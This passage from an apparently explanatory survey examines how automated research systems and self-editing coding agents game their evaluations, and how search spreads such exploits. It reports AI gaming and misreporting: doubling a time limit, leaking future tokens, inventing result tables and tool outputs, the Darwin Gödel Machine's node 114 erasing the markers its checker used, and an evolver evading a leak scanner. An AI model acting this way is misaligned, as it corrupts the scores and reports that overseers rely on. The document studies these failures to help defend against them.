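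The critic is probably right about the checkpoints too. The team recommended storage limits afterward, which suggests that there had been none to evade. Thousands of nearly identical copies of a network also would not have helped the experiment. The relaunch looks like a mistake as well, because a script that restarts from the beginning gets no closer to finishing unless it was written to resume from saved work. Dharna's correspondents, however, describe it as one of several "sneaky ways to run code for longer".

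Doubling the time limit counts as constraint circumvention, at least as an attempt, because the researchers intended experiments to finish within two hours. There was no written rule against the edit, but circumvention doesn't require one. If the model had no indication that the limit was deliberate, though, the edit is weak evidence that it was inclined to disregard what people wanted.

Another error from the same experiments shows why. The researchers had forgotten to create a results folder in the grokking template. In every run that produced a paper, the model noticed the error and fixed it, and Lu and colleagues list this as a benefit of having few guardrails. In both cases the model received an error message and changed the code to get rid of it. To treat the two differently, it would have needed to know that the researchers had set the time limit deliberately and left out the folder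 by mistake.

Working within the limit can also go wrong. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a research agent that was supposed to build a planner that searches through a tree of possible actions. When its training runs timed out, the agent gradually simplified the design until it had a basic version of a standard reinforcement learning method, which no longer tested the original idea. A person in this position could ask for more time, and so could an agent if the system gave it a way to.

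### Proposals without selection

The time-limit edit was one model's response to one error message. The archive held ideas, not experiment code, and work on each new idea started from the original template, so the four-hour limit did not carry over. Experiments also did not compete on their scores, so longer limits could not spread by producing better results.

Edits that extend the time limit could have spread in a different design. Suppose an archive holds ten versions of an experiment, and one has had its limit extended to four hours. If networks trained for longer make fewer errors, that version scores best and becomes a parent, and its offspring inherit the longer limit. After a few rounds the whole archive might have it, even if the model made such an edit only once.

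The retries did involve a weak kind of selection, because the system stopped asking for repairs once the code ran to the end. Any edit that made the error disappear would pass. With a chance $q$ of a time-limit edit on each retry, the chance of at least one in four retries is

$$1-(1-q)^4.$$

For $q = 0.02$, this is about 8%. Four attempts make a rare edit easier to find, but later ideas still start without it.

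The case therefore shows what a mutation operator may propose, but it gives little evidence of what evolutionary search favors. The deleted memory limit in the GPU placement problem is better evidence of that, because it arose in a search that scored its candidates. To measure the model's own tendency, researchers could show it the same timeout a few hundred times and count how often it edits the limit. They could then run two searches from the same starting code, one choosing parents by score and the other choosing them at random, to see how much selection adds.

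### Leaked text and invented results

Other errors in the AI Scientist's papers would have been more dangerous in a search, because they improved the reported results directly. Lu and colleagues found that a few ideas in the language modeling template "effectively cheat" by leaking information about later text. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, and a common measure of its error is perplexity:

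$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right).$$

Here $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token $x_t$ given only the earlier tokens. If that probability is always 1/4, perplexity is 4. Suppose a programmer adds a component that averages over the whole passage, including text the model has not reached yet. If the average reveals half the tokens, the model can predict those with probability 1, and perplexity falls to 2. The model has not become better at predicting text, and it would be useless for writing, because the later text would not exist yet.

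A leak of this kind, or a changed metric, meets the definition of gaming whether or not the language model that wrote the code detected it. Lu and colleagues report that the system sometimes changed a metric, such as the loss, and then compared the new numbers with the old baseline. For example, multiplying the loss by one half would make a network look twice as good.

Some comparisons were unfair. In one paper, the AI Scientist added a "style adapter" to a language model and reported strong results, but Lu and colleagues suspect the gain came partly from the extra weights. The system could run only a few experiments per idea, so it rarely had a chance to run controls such as a larger model without the adapter.

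The write-up stage introduced further errors. An early version of the instructions required every paper to include confidence intervals and ablations, which are tests that remove one component at a time. When the system had not run those tests, it sometimes invented a whole table of results. The team solved this by telling it to include only results it had observed. As with the false comments in ACES, being required to supply something it didn't have may be enough to explain why the model made it up. Another of the system's papers described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", although lower was better.

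The automated reviewer had little chance of catching such errors. It read the text of the paper but not the code, and it could not see the figures. Lu and colleagues tested it on 500 papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference, and compared its decisions with the real ones. It accepted 31% of the papers that the conference had rejected and rejected 39% of those that the conference had accepted, which gives a balanced accuracy of

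$$\frac{(1-0.31)+(1-0.39)}{2} = 0.65.$$

The paper puts the figure for human reviewers at 0.66, based on a NeurIPS experiment in which separate committees judged the same papers. The human reviewers made different mistakes, however, wrongly accepting only 17% of papers and wrongly rejecting 52%.

Wrong acceptances matter more when most papers are bad. If 10 papers in 100 deserve acceptance, a reviewer with GPT-4o's error rates accepts about 6 of those 10 and 28 of the other 90, so more than four-fifths of the accepted papers are undeserving. A search that used these reviews to choose parents would build mostly on bad papers, even before any of them had adapted to the reviewer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 95% of the rejected papers when it made the decisions itself. Counting only its scores of 8 or more as acceptances cut this to 20%.

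### Version 2 and the journal paper

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) introduced selection over code. It removed the human-written templates and replaced the fixed sequence of experiments with a tree search, because the first version's experiments had often been short-sighted. Each node in the tree is a version of the experiment code, and later experiments build on the versions that performed best. A component called the Experiment Progress Manager manages the search, which runs in several stages.

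In the first version, the leak that halved perplexity spoiled one paper, but in a tree search the leaking code would probably score best and become the starting point for the next stage. Later stages could also inherit a longer time limit, if the model could edit the limit and longer training improved the results. The relaunching script would be less likely to survive because it never finishes.

Choosing the best of several versions also inflates the reported result, because the winner's score is partly due to luck, as in the merging searches. Rerunning the winner with new random seeds would give a fairer estimate. A paper that reported only the original score would be misleading even if every experiment had been run honestly.

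Sakana AI announced in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that a paper from version 2 had passed peer review at an ICLR workshop, with the cooperation of the conference and the workshop's organizers. Workshops generally have a lower bar than the main conference. Reviewers also seldom rerun experiments, so peer review is not much of a test for leaks. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later described the system in *Nature*, with one variant that uses templates and one that doesn't.

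The 2024 paper recommended running the system in a container, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, with limits on storage and no internet access except to a literature database. A storage limit would have stopped the checkpoints, and a cap on the number of processes would have stopped the relaunches. A container alone would not protect a time limit written inside the experiment file. To protect the limit, the timer has to run outside the code that the model can edit, as it does in the released first version.

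It is unclear whether time-limit edits recurred in the later versions. Dharna and colleagues cite the papers on every version, but they print only the code changes that Sakana AI published in 2024. The developers told Dharna and colleagues that such attempts are easy to spot and patch at current levels of capability. That may be true of a changed number in a short file, but leaks and faulty comparisons are harder to spot. Lu and colleagues advised checking the code by hand before trusting any result.

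### Automated research on alignment

Automated researchers now also work on AI safety, where a gamed result could lead people to trust an unsafe model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, agents tried to reduce ten known failures in a language model, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods and data, and aimed to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities.

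This setup is easy to game. A model that refuses every request would do well on a jailbreak test, and one that disagrees with everything might appear free of sycophancy. Scoring several benchmarks together makes such shortcuts less useful, and the requirement to preserve general ability should penalize a model that refuses everything.

The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had trained. A trick that depended on the wording or scoring of particular tests would probably not have carried over to all three. This is good evidence that the best methods were genuine solutions, though a method that exploited a flaw shared by all the tests could also have passed. It is weaker evidence about what the agents tried along the way, since a search can discard many candidates that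 game the tests and still end with a genuine solution.

The study compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop a method for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods did better than the researchers' methods, and starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results. The comparison favors the agents somewhat, because the researchers could submit a method only once, while the agents could optimize against the benchmarks.

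*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the more serious risk lies in research without such clear measures. It focuses on research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither the agents nor the people supervising them notice. It sets aside sabotage by the agents and cases where they find no solution and everyone knows it. The paper argues that such undetected errors are likely because alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks, which are hard to supervise. One of these could be deciding whether a set of experiments justifies calling a new model safe. Testing on a held-out benchmark, the main safeguard in the study of the ten failures, would not settle that question, because people would still have to judge whether the benchmark measured the right thing.

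## The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a search in which a coding agent edits its own code. A change that makes the agent better at programming can therefore improve later edits too, unlike in AlphaEvolve, where the system that edits the programs stays the same. In 2025 the search more than doubled the agent's scores on two coding benchmarks, and most of the gains seem genuine. In a separate experiment on false claims of tool use, the agent with the highest score had disabled the check for those claims.

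The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. A real agent can't produce such proofs. For example, whether a new file-search tool helps depends on how the language model uses it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, May 2025; ICLR 2026) replaced the proof with a test on a coding benchmark.

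### How the agent edits itself

The first agent is deliberately simple. It consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two tools. One runs commands, and the other views files or overwrites them whole. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a parent from the archive.
2. Study the parent's logs from the benchmark and propose one feature to add.
3. Have the parent add that feature to its own code. The result is the child.
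4. Test the child on 10 coding tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code. On one of the two benchmarks, a child that does very well gets a further 140.
5. Put the child in the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is low.

Each main run produced 80 agents. On SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks, only 51.3% (about 41) could still edit code. The search discarded the rest, since an agent must be able to edit files to produce offspring.

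The chance of becoming a parent depends on an agent's score and on how many working children it already has:

$$p_i \propto \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks the agent solved and $n_i$ is its number of children that can edit code. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to pick it. Every agent in the archive has some chance of becoming a parent, except those with a perfect score.

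The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) distinguishes agents that update their model's weights from agents that update the scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model. The DGM updates only the scaffold and can't edit the search procedure, which includes the archive and the formula for choosing parents.

### Gains on two coding benchmarks

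In SWE-bench Verified, an agent must fix real problems in Python projects, often across several files. Polyglot consists mostly of single-file exercises in several programming languages. Over 80 iterations, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark.

The search used only 50 Polyglot tasks for its main comparison, and the score on those tasks rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The starting agent scored about the same on the 50 tasks as on the full benchmark, but the winning agent scored 7 points lower on the full benchmark. Some of the apparent gain was therefore luck or overfitting, as in the merging searches. The SWE-bench figure is not corrected for this, because it comes from tasks that the search also used to compare agents.

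The edits look like ordinary engineering. Agent 24 in the SWE-bench run replaced the whole-file overwrite with a command that swaps one piece of text for another and fails if the original text occurs more than once. Many later agents built on it. Other edits let the agent view a file by line range, make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best, or consult a record of what it had already tried.

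To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; always edit the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, but always edit the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

When the first agent wrote every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full DGM, so letting improved agents do the editing added 11. The archive mattered more. Without it, a bad edit hampers everything after it, and the search made no progress on Polyglot. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a search that always edits the best agent would have passed over them.

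These comparisons probably rest on few runs, since one SWE-bench run takes about two weeks. On Polyglot, three runs of the full DGM averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Its lead over the other versions on that benchmark is well above that, though the other versions' scores may vary more.

The transfer tests are the best evidence against gaming. Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent from each run on a different benchmark or with a different language model.

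| Evolved on | Tested on | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

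The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the 30.7% scored by the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. A trick that exploited SWE-bench's tests would not have helped on Polyglot, so the agent had evidently become better at programming tasks in general.

The agent evolved on Polyglot is a weaker case. During that search, o3-mini solved the benchmark tasks while Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the edits. When either of two Claude models solved the tasks instead, the evolved agent scored only about one point higher than the initial agent. Zhang and colleagues read these results as further evidence of generality, but the results fit better with an agent adapted to o3-mini, which would be overfitting to a model rather than gaming.

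### False claims of tool use

When its context grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text, without calling the tool. In one log, it reported that six database tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, though none had run. The invented result stayed in the model's context, so the agent went on as if its code had passed.

The invented logs are better described as an error by the model than as the system hacking its reward function, which is how Sakana AI's announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, presents them. The benchmark runs its own tests on the finished code, so an invented log doesn't raise the agent's score and may hide a bug the agent could have fixed.

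The DGM gamed its evaluation when Zhang and colleagues asked it to fix this error. In an experiment described in the paper's appendix, they ran the search for 150 iterations with a new score. The agent's code wrote special markers into the log whenever it made a real tool call. An evaluator then searched the model's own plain text for those markers, which could appear there only if the model had imitated a tool call.

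Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks, and its score was the average

$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}(a_j + b_j).$$

For task $j$, $a_j$ ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the evaluator detected an imitated call. The second term, $b_j$, adds at most one more point if the model used a tool every time the agent called the model, and counts only if the evaluator detected no imitation. The maximum score for each task is therefore 2. An agent that scored 2, 2 and 1 on the three tasks would average 1.67.

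That was the score of node 96 (the paper's label for one agent in the archive), the second highest in the run. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool calls to better detect invented ones. Later edits included several attempted fixes, such as deleting an invented call from the model's output when the agent's code found that no tool had run.

Zhang and colleagues judge that node 96 reduced the problem without gaming the score. This seems right, but it is less clear-cut than it sounds, because deleting the invented text also deletes what the evaluator looks for. However, the deletion also removes the false claim itself, so the model no longer reads that its tests have passed.

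Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. The last one replaced the markers with a different log format, which left the model with no markers to imitate. The model could still invent tool calls, but the evaluator could no longer distinguish them from honest text. The repair program that deleted its answer files similarly removed what its evaluator needed to detect failure.

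This edit is both gaming and constraint circumvention, because the agent was instructed not to change the markers. It is a clearer case than the AI Scientist's time-limit edits, where no such instruction is known. But it doesn't establish an intention to deceive. A comment in the new code describes a "structured format instead of text markers", as a programmer might describe a routine cleanup. A model that was tidying the log and overlooked the instruction could have made the same edit. The search gave the edit the highest score in the archive regardless of the model's intent.

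### Hiding a check and protecting it

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification. They report that gaming was more frequent when the agents could see those functions, but they give no counts for either condition, so how much the hiding helped is unknown. An effect in this direction is plausible, since an agent that can read a check can write code to suit it.

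Hiding the functions did not protect the markers, because the agent could edit the code that contained them. The instruction to leave them alone also revealed that they mattered. The check depended on evidence that the agent produced, so the agent could withhold that evidence even without knowing how the evaluator used it.

A more reliable design would record tool calls outside the agent's code, on the machine that runs the tools. If that record contains five calls and the model's text describes seven, the model invented two. An agent could then change its own log format without affecting the score. One remaining loophole is that the $b_j$ term rewards using a tool at every step, so an agent could earn it by running a pointless command each time.

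The scores also rest on only three tasks. Zhang and colleagues used so few because an agent that invents tool calls on one task is likely to do so on others. But if an agent invented them on 20% of tasks, independently, it would still complete three tasks without a false claim 51% of the time. A high score would be weak evidence that the problem was fixed, even if the markers were intact.

Sakana AI says that agents removed the markers "in some cases", but the paper describes only node 114. One documented lineage in one run shows that such an edit can occur and can outscore others, but it is not enough to estimate how often a self-editing agent would make one.

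The archive kept both node 96 and node 114, and any children of node 114 would have inherited the altered log. The rule against perfect scorers may have kept node 114 from becoming a parent, depending on how the team converted a score out of 2 into the share that the formula uses. If so, the protection was accidental, because a similar agent with a score of 1.9 would have been a favored parent.

Sakana AI credits the archive's record of every code change with exposing the edit. Someone still had to read that record, and a perfect score is an obvious place to start. A cheating candidate with a middling score would attract less attention unless something like Vesper's inspector read every candidate.

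### Judging an agent by its descendants

Later work has changed how the search chooses parents and how much of itself the agent can edit. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Their search pools the results of each agent and all its descendants:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tasks passed by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tasks attempted by } a \text{ and its descendants}}.$$

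CMP stands for clade metaproductivity, where a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tasks, but its two children pass only 2 of 10 each. A's estimated CMP is 10/30, or 33%. Agent B passes only 4 of 10, but its two children pass 6 and 7, so its estimated CMP is 17/30, or 57%, and the search would usually build on B.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing a poor agent early. On SWE-bench Verified, it reached higher accuracy than the DGM with 2.38 times less processor time. Wang and colleagues then took an agent evolved with GPT-5 mini and ran it with GPT-5 on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, where it matched the best officially checked human-designed agents.

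The search chooses its final agent by a low estimate of each agent's success rate instead of the average. With a 5% cutoff, an agent that passed 3 of 3 tasks is scored at about 47%, while one that passed 80 of 100 is scored at about 73%. This guards against choosing an agent that was merely lucky, but it does not protect against gaming, because an agent whose cheat works every time looks very reliable.

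Pooling could even make a cheat more influential. If an honest agent passes 4 of 10 tasks and its three cheating descendants each pass all 10, the agent's estimate is 34/40, or 85%. The search would then produce more offspring from that agent and its cheating descendants. The method's theory assumes that only the final agent's evaluation score matters, so any flaw in the evaluator becomes part of the goal.

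### Editing the editor

The DGM's method of turning benchmark logs into instructions for the next edit is fixed and designed for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that step editable too. A hyperagent is one program that contains both the part that solves tasks and the part that rewrites the program. In the main experiments, the model's weights, the evaluation and the method for choosing parents stayed fixed.

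On the full Polyglot benchmark, the median score over five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the DGM's. Outside coding, the evolved agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a paper with a median accuracy of 71% on new papers, compared with 63% for the reviewer from the second AI Scientist. The first agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning to format them correctly.

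Another task was to write a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The score came from a separate measure of the robot's movement, so the agent could not raise it just by writing a reward function that was easy to satisfy. The median score on a new movement task rose from 0.060 to 0.372. A version of the DGM that the researchers had adapted by hand to both tasks scored 59% on the first and 0.348 on the second. The hyperagents' lead over this version was not statistically significant, but they did not need to be adapted by hand.

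The researchers write that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify every part of itself, including the choice of parents and the evaluation. They report preliminary experiments with an editable choice of parents. An agent that controlled this choice could give its own descendants more chances without solving more tasks, and an agent that could edit the evaluation could give itself a perfect score. A fixed evaluator limits what the system can improve, but without one, the system would have no trustworthy measure of improvement. The 2025 paper suggests keeping an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest.

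### Evo-Bench and the protected evaluator

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that keeps the evaluator out of the editing agent's reach. It tested how well nine language models could improve a harness, another name for the scaffold. Each model, called the evolver, edited a harness for a different, fixed model and could request up to 20 evaluations on 160 visible tasks. The researchers then froze its chosen harness and tested it on 448 other tasks. Each evolver revised one harness repeatedly, without an archive, so the search is simpler than the DGM's.

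The starting harness scored 29.7 on the hidden tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol raised this to 46.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 to 45.8, close to the 47.5 that human-built harnesses scored. Most of the gain came from web search tasks, for which the starting harness had no search tool.

Scores on the visible tasks overstated performance. Kimi K2.7 Code's final harness scored 45.9 on them but 38.7 on the hidden ones. The visible tasks may be slightly easier, since another evolver's run on them began at 33.0, but that would account for only about half of the gap.

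The evolver could read the visible tasks' expected answers and the logs of earlier attempts, which it needed to diagnose failures. It could write only to the harness and a scratch area. The scoring code ran elsewhere, and the model solving the tasks received a read-only copy of the harness and a version of each task without the answers. An edit like node 114's could still change what the harness logged, but not the scorer or the separate record of the model's actions.

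Huang and colleagues concentrated on three kinds of gaming:

- **Passing on protected information.** An evolver might copy what it had seen into the harness or try to interfere with the scoring. Separate sandboxes were the main defense. Copied answers would also have been useless on the hidden tasks.
- **Finding the benchmark's answers online.** Search tasks require web access, so the researchers could not block it. They scanned retrieved pages for known benchmark data and gave a trial zero if such data reached the model.
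- **Evading the scanner.** A model might paraphrase, encode or conceal what it had retrieved. A language model audited the complete logs of every run for signs of this.

The audit found evasion by only one of the nine evolvers, MiniMax M3. Huang and colleagues scored the affected trials as zero, which gave MiniMax M3 a corrected score of 41.4, fifth among the nine. They don't say how many trials were affected, and they give no counts for the other two kinds of gaming. Each model had a single run, so the result doesn't rule out evasion by the other eight.

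Hidden tasks offer little protection against this kind of cheating because their answers may be online too. A harness that finds and disguises leaked answers could therefore score well on both sets. The evolver's instructions prohibited concealing the model's actions, but as with the DGM's markers, a written rule did not prevent the behavior, and the researchers needed a separate check to find it.

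### Losing safety behavior

Misevolution is the loss of safe behavior as an agent modifies itself. An agent can lose a safeguard without gaming the score if the score doesn't measure that safeguard, just as merged models can lose their refusals.

Frozen weights reduce this risk but don't remove it. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time. If the scaffold makes three independent attempts and picks the most complete answer, the chance that at least one attempt complies is

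$$1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271.$$

The DGM discovered a workflow of making repeated attempts and then choosing among them, because it helps with programming. If this workflow changed which requests the agents refuse, SWE-bench and Polyglot would not detect it. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks omit properties such as safety, self-improvement could amplify misalignment over successive generations. They found no harmful or malicious behavior in their agents, which is reassuring about the edits they reviewed. However, the scores they report measure programming and false claims of tool use, not whether later agents still refuse the requests that the first agent refused.

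Node 114 is the closest example in these experiments. It lost a safeguard, the markers that let people check its claims, and its score went up as a result. In an opposite example from Evo-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's harness gained code that removes passwords and similar credentials, and a guard against sending emails that the user wanted only as drafts. These additions were for the general agent tasks, where such mistakes may well have lowered the score.

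Ren and colleagues note that changes to a scaffold are usually easier to reverse than changes to a model's weights. If someone noticed that a safeguard had been lost, restoring an earlier version of the code would bring it back. A direct way to detect the loss would be to give every new agent the same set of harmful requests as its parent and compare how often each refuses.

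## Whether search reaches gaming before genuine solutions

When a task leaves plenty of room for improvement, a search will usually find genuine improvements before it finds a way to game the score. As genuine improvements get rarer, the next gain is more likely to come from gaming, and a gamed candidate with the top score can take over a population in a few rounds. The support for this is partly arithmetic and partly experimental, and most of the experiments are small. The arithmetic separates how often the mutation operator produces a gamed candidate from how far selection then spreads it.

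### How soon a gamed candidate appears

Suppose each new candidate has the same chance $h$ of gaming the evaluator, whatever the other candidates do. By the formula used for the AI Scientist's retries, the chance that at least one of $N$ candidates does so is

$$1-(1-h)^N.$$

If $h$ is one in a thousand, the chance that at least one gamed candidate gets through is 63% for 1,000 candidates and 99.3% for 5,000, roughly the number in one of Bérczi's AlphaEvolve runs. Checks that stop 99% of gamed candidates reduce $h$ to one in 100,000, which can be good enough for a short search but not for a long one. The chance is then 5% for 5,000 candidates, but above 99.9% for a million, about as many as FunSearch sampled.

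Genuine improvements obey the same formula with their own chance, $g$. To work out which comes first, ignore every candidate that is neither gamed nor an improvement. The first one left is gamed with probability

$$\frac{h}{g+h}.$$

If each candidate has a 1% chance ($g$) of being a genuine improvement and a 0.1% chance ($h$) of gaming the score, the search finds gaming first 9% of the time. Genuine improvements get harder to find as the score approaches the best that honest work can reach. If $g$ falls to 0.01% while $h$ stays the same, the search finds gaming first 91% of the time.

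Suppose $g$ starts at 1% and halves after every genuine improvement, while $h$ stays at 0.1%. The chance of making three genuine improvements before any gaming is

$$\frac{10}{11}\times\frac{5}{6}\times\frac{2.5}{3.5}\approx 0.54,$$

and the chance of making four is 0.30. A typical run would make real progress and then turn up an exploit. On an impossible task $g$ is zero from the start, and gaming is the only way to raise the score.

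These rates are invented, and the assumption that $h$ is the same on every task is weak. An average of 0.1% could also mean that 10% of candidates game the evaluator on one task in a hundred and none do on the other 99. Searches of 5,000 candidates would then produce gaming on 1% of tasks instead of 99.3%, so an average over many tasks is a poor guide to what a long search on one of them will produce.

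The chance that search reaches gaming first also depends on the setup. Whole-file edits let a model change limits that small edits leave alone, and a model can more easily write code to suit a check that it can read. The chance can also change during a run, because a parent program that games the check becomes an example to imitate when it is included in the prompt. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on series of text games that contained an exploit. Models often needed several games to discover it, and those that had used it once were much more likely to use it again. Part of that increase may only reflect differences between games, since both first and repeated use are more likely where the exploit is easy to find.

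### How fast selection spreads it

Consider a search that fills each new generation by tournaments. It draws two candidates at random, copies the one with the higher score, and repeats until the generation is full. If a share $x$ of the population has the top score, a tournament fails to copy one of them only when both draws miss. The share in the next generation is therefore

$$1-(1-x)^2.$$

Starting from 1%, the share almost doubles in each of the first few rounds. It reaches 72% after seven rounds and 99.4% after nine.

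This assumes that offspring keep whatever earned the top score, but a language model that rewrites programs may remove a trick by accident. If rewriting removes the trick from 40% of the offspring, the trick's share of the population levels off at one third. If rewriting removes it more than half the time, it dies out. A trick can also disappear by chance. In a population of 100, a 1% share is one candidate, and the chance that none of the 100 tournaments draws it is $0.99^{200}$, or 13%. Many searches prevent such losses by always keeping the best candidate, which protects exploits as well as good ideas.

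An archive slows the spread of gamed candidates. If a gamed candidate holds one of 1,000 occupied cells in MAP-Elites, the algorithm picks a gamed parent one time in 1,000 until that candidate's offspring fill other cells.

Genuine improvements spread as fast as gamed ones, so this process doesn't favor gaming by itself. Gamed programs have an advantage because their scores can go much higher. In the circle-packing puzzle, no honest program can score above 2.88, while gamed programs reported more than 10 billion. Once a score like that is in the population, a program with a real improvement from 2.63 to 2.64 loses every tournament against it. Ishibashi and colleagues warn that one such candidate can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless, but they did not measure this effect.

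In a less extreme case from *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), the best genuine programs for a cloud-scheduling task called CloudCast scored about 0.01, while gamed ones typically exceeded 0.015. One gamed program looked for the evaluator in the chain of functions that had called it and tried to use the evaluator to compare solutions before choosing one. The chosen solution may still have been valid, in which case this was constraint circumvention and the score was accurate.

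The researchers dealt with the problem by discarding every CloudCast score above 0.015. The filter removes most of the exploits, but it would also remove a genuine program that broke the record by a wide margin. It also runs after the search ends, so it doesn't recover the rounds spent building on parent programs that gamed the score.

Some scores have a maximum that genuine solutions can reach. If the score is the share of tests passed, genuine solutions and programs that game the tests can both reach 100%, and selection can't separate them. A search that replaces its best program only when a new one scores higher will then keep whichever program reached 100% first.

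### Selecting on a noisy score

Selection favors errors even when no candidate exploits anything. Write a candidate's score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is its true quality and $X$ is the evaluator's error. If $V$ and $X$ are independent, follow bell curves and average zero, the expected true quality of a candidate with score $u$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,u,$$

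where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$ are the variances, a measure of how widely each varies. If the variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real.

With 1,000 candidates and both standard deviations equal to 1, for example, the top score will be about 4.6 on average, and the winner's true quality about 2.3. A perfect evaluator would have found a candidate with a quality of about 3.2. The winner's score is twice its true quality, but the search still makes good progress. It does worse when the candidates have become alike. If the standard deviation of true quality is only a quarter of the error's, only about 6% (1/17) of the apparent gain is real.

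The gain can vanish altogether if the error is heavy-tailed, which means that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when one accepts only candidates that score above a threshold $t$ and keeps raising it. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.) Under certain conditions, they proved that

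$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid X+V\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V].$$

In other words, the candidates with the most extreme scores are on average no better than candidates picked at random. This result requires the error to be independent of true quality and sufficiently heavy-tailed, and true quality to have a finite average and a clearly lighter tail. Under these conditions, an enormous score almost always comes from one enormous error. If the error's tail is light enough instead, and true quality has no upper limit, raising the score threshold raises true quality without limit.

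A bug in an evaluator can act like a heavy tail. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds a million points regardless of quality. A search of 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one such candidate. If it does, one of them wins, and the winner's expected quality is only average.

The theorem is a limited model of evolutionary search because it covers a single selection step, with no offspring. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that error and quality don't seem to be independent in practice. A score with a fixed maximum can't produce endlessly large errors, so they suggest capping the score as one remedy. They also tested two open reward models. One gave roughly bell-shaped scores to 16,000 passages written by a language model, which suggests light-tailed error. But ordinary text is a milder test than a search over programs that can report any score.

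Repeated selection on the same test cases adds a further problem, because every comparison reveals something about those cases. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, derives a limit on the resulting inflation. In his simplest case, the search learns only whether each new candidate beats the current best. If it runs for $T$ rounds on $N$ randomly drawn test cases, and the score has a range of $B$, then with probability at least $1-\beta$ no measured score exceeds the true average by more than

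$$r=B\sqrt{\frac{(T+1)\ln 2+\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

For ten rounds, three test cases and 95% confidence, $r$ is 1.33 times the whole range of the score, so the formula guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a result to within a tenth of the range would take about 530 test cases. The formula covers the worst case, and most searches should inflate their scores by less. But Gallego also proves that inflation can grow at the same rate, proportional to $\sqrt{T/N}$, if programs can recognize which test case they are running on. Many programs can do this because they often receive the size or type of their input directly.

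### How often models game tests without evolution

Several benchmarks measure how often language models game tests when no search selects among their answers. These rates are the closest we have to a measured value of $h$.

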